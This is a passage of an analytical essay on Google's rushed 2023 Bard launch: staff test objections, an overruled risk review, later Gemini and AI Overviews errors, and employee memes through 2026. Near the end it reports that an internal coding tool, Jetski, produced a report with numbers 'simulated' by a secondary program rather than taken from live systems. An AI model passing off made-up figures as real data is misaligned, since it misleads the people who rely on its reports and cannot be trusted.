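In *Chaos Inside Google*, Dupré read this as a retreat from how Google had first advertised Bard. But a spokesperson had already distinguished Bard from search, telling Search Engine Land soon after its first article on Bard that the chatbot was "a standalone experience, not in Search". Google had caused the confusion itself, because Pichai's post of 6 February introduced Bard and then showed AI-written answers to two search queries, one about learning the piano or guitar and the other about constellations. According to the spokesperson, those answers belonged to search, so the doubtful statement about Orion that Zhao and colleagues attributed to Bard was probably an example of the search features.

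Krawczyk corrected the employee about Bard but did not answer the main question. Whether or not Bard was a separate product, Google was also about to put text from language models into its search results, where a false statement could do more damage because people go there for facts. Calling Bard a companion for the imagination did not solve the problem for Bard either, since Google's own example had been a factual question about astronomy.

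Pichai responded to a blunt comment that read, "Launching AI seems like a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy." He laughed and said, "I disagree with the premise of this question," according to Neowin's *Google's Bard head reportedly says the upcoming chatbot AI is not only*. He said Google had been working on AI for a long time, but that the employee was right "in the sense that, we have to stay focused on users" and build things that matter to them.

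The history of Meena and LaMDA supports what Pichai said about Google's research. Mollman added that, according to Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, it began in 2015 as "a counterweight to Google". But a company can study a technology for years and still rush to announce a product. The employee was complaining about the decision to release, and by December Google had already moved whole teams in response to a competitor. Pichai could have defended that as a sensible reaction to new evidence of what the public wanted, but instead he defended Google's experience, which the employee had not questioned.

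Pichai's only comment on Bard's purpose was that it was important to acknowledge that it was "experimental" and had limitations. MSPoweruser's *Google causes confusion within workforce about leadership's exact plans for Bard* relayed CNBC's report that "inconsistent answers from executives" had left employees confused. The release schedule was also unclear. Neowin reported that Pichai told the meeting to expect more details about the public release after Google's annual developers conference, which took place in May. But Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, 19 days after Krawczyk stressed that it "has not launched".

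## From internal objections to public release, and the years since

### What the staff tests found

Google began its companywide test of Bard on 14 February 2023, the day before Pichai asked every employee to join in. According to Business Insider, thousands of testers inside and outside the company were already sending feedback on the quality, safety and groundedness of its answers. Maxwell and Langley (2023) reported in *Leaked messages show Googlers are taking out their frustrations over layoffs* that Google had told employees to flag anything that resembled medical or financial advice, because wrong answers on those subjects carried a high risk.

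Some employees used the test to protest the layoffs. One asked Bard to imagine a company that had laid off 12,000 people and whose chief executive then sent a "cheerful email" asking staff to play with its chatbot. Bard replied that the request was inappropriate. The exchange probably embarrassed management, but it is weak evidence about Bard because the employee worded the question to invite that answer.

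Other testers found answers that could get someone killed. One employee wrote that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. Another said its answers on scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". A third called it "a pathological liar". Bloomberg's reporters saw these comments in screenshots of an internal discussion, according to the version of their investigation in Insurance Journal. They did not print Bard's answers or say how many questions the testers asked, so the error rate is unknown. The diving answers are more worrying than the landing advice, because a holiday diver might well ask a chatbot how quickly to surface, while hardly anyone will land a plane on its instructions.

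Also in February, an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many of them agreed that Bard contradicted itself or made egregious mistakes on simple factual questions. Seven thousand is about 9 percent of the roughly 80,000 employees who tested Bard, and not everyone who viewed the note necessarily agreed with it. Still, the note is better evidence of doubts about the product than the memes CNBC had described earlier that month, because the employee criticized Bard's answers and asked Google not to launch it, while the memes were mostly about executives.

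A test is supposed to turn up bad answers, so the complaints alone do not show that Google was wrong to release Bard. Whether it was wrong depends on what Google did about the complaints in the five weeks before the release.

### The disputed risk evaluation

In March, two reviewers from the Responsible Innovation group submitted their risk evaluation of Bard to Jen Gennai, the group's director. Bloomberg and the New York Times both reported in April that she had set aside the reviewers' conclusion, and she replied to both. The two news reports differ on what she changed and who made the decision.

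| | Reviewers' conclusion | What Gennai did | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg's sources | Bard was not ready because it could cause harm | Overruled the evaluation | Gennai, by implication |
| The Times's sources | Google should block the release, because Bard was not ready despite its safeguards | Removed the recommendation and played down the risks | No one named |
| Gennai | Reviewers of an experiment were not supposed to say whether it should proceed | "Corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added risks | Senior leaders in product, research and business |

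These accounts can be reconciled, because Gennai could have added new risks to the document while lowering the severity of others. She told the Times, according to Communications Today, that the reviewers should not have made a recommendation at all. She probably did remove their recommendation, as this view gave her a reason to and neither newspaper quoted her as denying it. It is harder to judge whether she also played down the risks, since the claim came from two anonymous people and neither newspaper published the document. Bloomberg's sources were also anonymous and may have been the same people, so the two reports are not necessarily independent.

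Gennai told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had "escalated the resulting analysis" to the senior leaders, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. But the analysis she escalated included her changes. If the recommendation was gone by then, the leaders may have approved the release without knowing that two reviewers wanted to block it, unless they heard about it some other way. Whether they knew matters more than whether Gennai formally overruled anyone, because they could not weigh an objection they hadn't heard.

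Her argument about experiments has some merit. Reviewers who are good at identifying harms may not be the right people to weigh them against a product's benefits, and a small trial puts fewer people at risk. But this trial was going to include members of the public, and calling the chatbot an experiment doesn't make bad diving advice less dangerous.

Google told the Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of its internal debates about the risks. Pichai had already called Bard "experimental" on 6 February, so the March evaluation cannot be the reason for that label, but it may have influenced the restrictions on the release.

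The reviewers had little formal power. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for the cloud division's work and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. Current and former workers said Google had told its safety and ethics staff not to obstruct its generative AI tools or try to get them cancelled. Ethics employees said speaking up had become futile.

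Microsoft's ethics staff had raised similar concerns about its chatbot. In mid-March the company laid off what remained of one of its largest technology ethics teams, though it said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. That month Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about "things that can be fixed later". He thought the first company to introduce a product would win in the long run, and that a lead of weeks could be enough.

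In a leaked recording quoted by Prakash, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, answered the charge that Google was late by saying that this was "the very first minute of a new game". If Kurian was right, Google would have had time to spend a few more weeks on the reviewers' objections.

### The limited release of 21 March

Google opened Bard on 21 March to adults in the United States and Britain who joined a waitlist. Liedtke (2023) reports in *Google just opened up a waitlist for its ‘Bard’ chatbot* that the company would not say how many people it would admit. Bard had its own website, separate from the search engine. Google limited the number of exchanges in a conversation, and a pop-up notice warned users that Bard was an experiment and would not always be right. Users could often choose between several drafts of an answer, and could click "Google it" for suggested searches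 to check what Bard had written.

*Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), the blog post that announced the release, deliberately included a mistake. It showed Bard recommending easy indoor plants and giving the scientific name of one as *Zamioculcas zamioculcas* instead of *Zamioculcas zamiifolia*. Google had evidently checked this example, which was an improvement on February. The plant name was also a much milder illustration of Bard's errors than an answer about diving.

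Pichai warned employees in a memo that day that "things will go wrong." He added that Google had taken a responsible approach and had invited 10,000 trusted testers to try Bard. A harmless mishap followed within hours. When Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher, asked Bard whose side it took in the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google, its answer expressed hope that the court would break up the company's monopoly.

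Google's limit on exchanges resembled one Microsoft had imposed on Bing after long conversations in which Bing likened one reporter to Hitler and urged another to leave his wife. The limit could reduce such behaviour but could not prevent a dangerous answer to a user's first question. The "Google it" button helped people who already doubted an answer, but Bard's false answers sounded confident.

Some Google employees told Bloomberg that the company's safety checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Early tests by journalists, collected in Smithsonian magazine's *Google Launches A.I. Chatbot*, gave this view some support. Bard refused to explain how to make mustard gas at home and would not write misinformation about Covid-19 vaccines. It also tended to avoid medical, legal and financial advice. Staff had been flagging two of those three categories since February,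 so their testing may have worked there. It is unclear whether Google ever corrected Bard's answers on aviation and diving, which fell outside those categories.

An anonymous Google employee who had tested Bard called it "definitely more dull" than its rivals. "It will say false things or just copy text verbatim," the employee told Vox, "but it doesn't go off the rails." That distinction probably best explains why colleagues disagreed so sharply about Bard's safety. Bard was less likely than Bing to threaten or manipulate a user, and its defenders could fairly call that safer. The reviewers were worried about inaccurate and dangerous statements, which a chatbot can make even when it is polite.

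Tests of Bard's accuracy had mixed results. Bard could not say how the AI researcher Oren Etzioni was related to Eli Etzioni, while ChatGPT correctly answered that they were father and son. After the Associated Press spent several hours with Bard, Liedtke (2023), in *Google's AI-powered Bard is put to the test*, reported some excellent answers, some errors and a warning from Bard that "I'm not perfect". Neither Bloomberg nor the Times, writing within about a month of the release, reported that anyone was harmed by following Bard's advice.

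### Images, pizza and a missing safety report

Google renamed Bard Gemini in February 2024. At the beginning of that month, it had added a feature that could create pictures of people, for which it soon apologised. The feature's mistakes included showing racially diverse groups when users asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, and adding non-white people to pictures of the American Founding Fathers (MobileSyrup, 2024). Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after the feature's release. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote, "It's clear that this feature missed the mark."

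The fault arose because Google, trying to avoid bias, had tuned the program to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense. A few historical requests would have exposed the problem. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, blamed it "mostly" on a lack of thorough testing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*. Pichai told staff that the offensive responses were "completely unacceptable", according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). He promised better launch processes and more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A year earlier, a Google spokesperson had drawn much the same lesson from the telescope error.

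In May 2024 Google put AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above ordinary search results in the United States. Within about two weeks people were sharing summaries that recommended eating rocks or using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, explained the causes in a post, *AI Overviews*. Few websites seriously discuss how many rocks a person should eat, and one that covered the question had republished a satirical article. The glue advice came from a discussion forum.

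These errors differed from Bard's mistake about the telescope. In the rocks example, Reid said the summary "faithfully linked" to a real page. In 2023 Reid had described connecting a language model to search results as a remedy, but that works only if the program can also distinguish jokes from advice. The employee who asked at the March 2023 all-hands meeting why Google wanted to use language models to find true information had identified a real weakness.

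In a defense of the product quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, Reid said Google had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. That is a low rate, and people naturally shared the strangest answers they could find. But the figure does not show how often AI Overviews were false, because a summary can be wrong about a telescope without violating any content policy.

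In 2025, people outside Google also complained that it was moving too hastily. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety test results. Fortune (2025) reported that a Google spokesperson did not answer when asked whether British or American government institutes had tested the model, although Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models. At an international summit in Seoul, Google had promised public transparency about such evaluations, except where the information was commercially sensitive or would increase risk.

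Google later published a six-page model card. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the document "meager" and saw evidence of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency", according to Fortune. Because the report came late, people outside the company could not check the tests when the model came out, though the delay does not prove that Google skipped them. Employees in 2023 similarly could not see how executives had weighed the objections to Bard.

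### Too slow or too fast

Google's leaders have since regretted moving too slowly more than moving too fast. In December 2025, Brin said the company "messed up" by investing too little in the Transformer after publishing the design in 2017 (Stanford eCorner, *Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025). He added that Google was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", and credited OpenAI with going ahead.

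Later in the same talk, a student asked how to avoid repeating earlier mistakes, and Brin gave the opposite advice. He recalled Google Glass, the company's smart glasses, and said he had "tried to commercialize it too quickly", before it was cheap or polished enough. Outside expectations and expenses then grew until the team had to deliver by a certain time. Although he was not talking about Bard, his description fits February 2023 rather well.

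Pichai defended the delay more than Brin did. At a Salesforce conference in October 2025, he gave "credit to OpenAI" for releasing a chatbot first, NDTV reported, and compared the surprise to YouTube's sudden appearance when Google was working on video search. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2025), he said Google's own chatbot "still had a lot of issues at that time" and that in a different world the company would probably have released it "maybe a few months down the line". If he was counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, that is roughly when Bard came out, and ChatGPT changed Google's schedule less than the code red suggests. Yet in March the reviewers thought Bard still had serious issues, despite the extra months.

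Google was by then in a much stronger position. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a code red of his own over competition from Gemini. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that the company had entered a "golden era" of discovery and product speed, and that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming". In October 2026 Alphabet said the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (PPC Land, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*, 2026).

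The mistakes of February 2023 evidently did no lasting commercial damage, but whether the hurry helped is less clear. Google had its own chips, data centres and decades of research, as Brin pointed out, and it could put Gemini on Android phones around the world, so it might have caught up even if it had released Bard several weeks later. Reaching a billion users also does not mean that the reviewers were wrong, because they had judged how likely Bard was to cause harm.

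### Memegen from 2024 to 2026

Google tried to reduce conflict on Memegen after employees began arguing there about the war in Gaza in late 2023. Some voted down posts they disagreed with, which made those posts harder to find. In February 2024 the company's moderators called coordinated downvoting a "bullying tactic" and reported a dramatic rise in complaints, according to WRAL. That month Google started work on removing the thumbs-down button and the scores that showed how popular other people's memes were. It expected the changes to take effect later that year. Google said employees had complained that downvotes made them feel bad and that the scores made the board too competitive.

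Employees suspected another motive. "The changes will kill Memegen," one wrote. "Which is, of course, the point." More than 8,000 colleagues liked the post, about twice as many as had liked the tribute to the board. The suspicion was reasonable, because without visible scores employees could no longer see that thousands of others shared a complaint, and executives could more easily dismiss it as one person's joke. Google still allowed staff to mock the company and its policies, provided they did not attack individuals. It is unclear whether that rule would have allowed "Dear Sundar."

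The board survived, and Langley's *Googlers poke fun at a policy against making election memes* reported that employees were still joking there that November. It is uncertain how much of the 2024 plan Google carried out. In June 2026, 404 Media reported thumbs-up counts for individual memes, so Google had either kept some popularity figures, restored them, or left them visible to some employees. The article mentioned only upvotes, which is consistent with the removal of the thumbs-down button but does not confirm it.

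By then the jokes were about using AI at work. Pichai had announced that AI generated 75 percent of Google's new code. On 19 May 2026, as the company's annual developer conference opened, an employee edited a picture of the stage presentation to read, "I/O announces entirely new ways to slop", using the slang for worthless AI output. In another meme that day, AI "writes an operating system" on the conference stage but "invents fake proto fields" (nonexistent parts of a data format) in the author's own work.

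The most popular meme that 404 Media described concerned Jetski, an internal coding tool. An employee had asked Jetski where the numbers in a report came from, and it replied that a secondary program had "simulated" them instead of taking them from live systems. The caption read, "Thanks Jetski, very useful report." Testers had made a similar complaint about Bard in 2023, that it made things up and presented them as fact. The employees who posted memes in 2026 were complaining about tools they had to use and whose output they could check, unlike most of those who posted in February 2023.

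One employee told 404 Media that Google had made its engineering culture "stable and intentionally slow", and that the pressure to speed up with AI now conflicted with it. AI had made code quick to write, but people still had to review and test it. Another employee described burnout from constantly changing priorities and was looking for a job elsewhere. A Google spokesperson replied that the company encouraged engineers to "vigorously test and critique our internal tools" and used their feedback to improve them. The reply was friendlier than the one employees got at the 2023 all-hands meeting, but it was about the quality of the tools rather than the pressure to use them.
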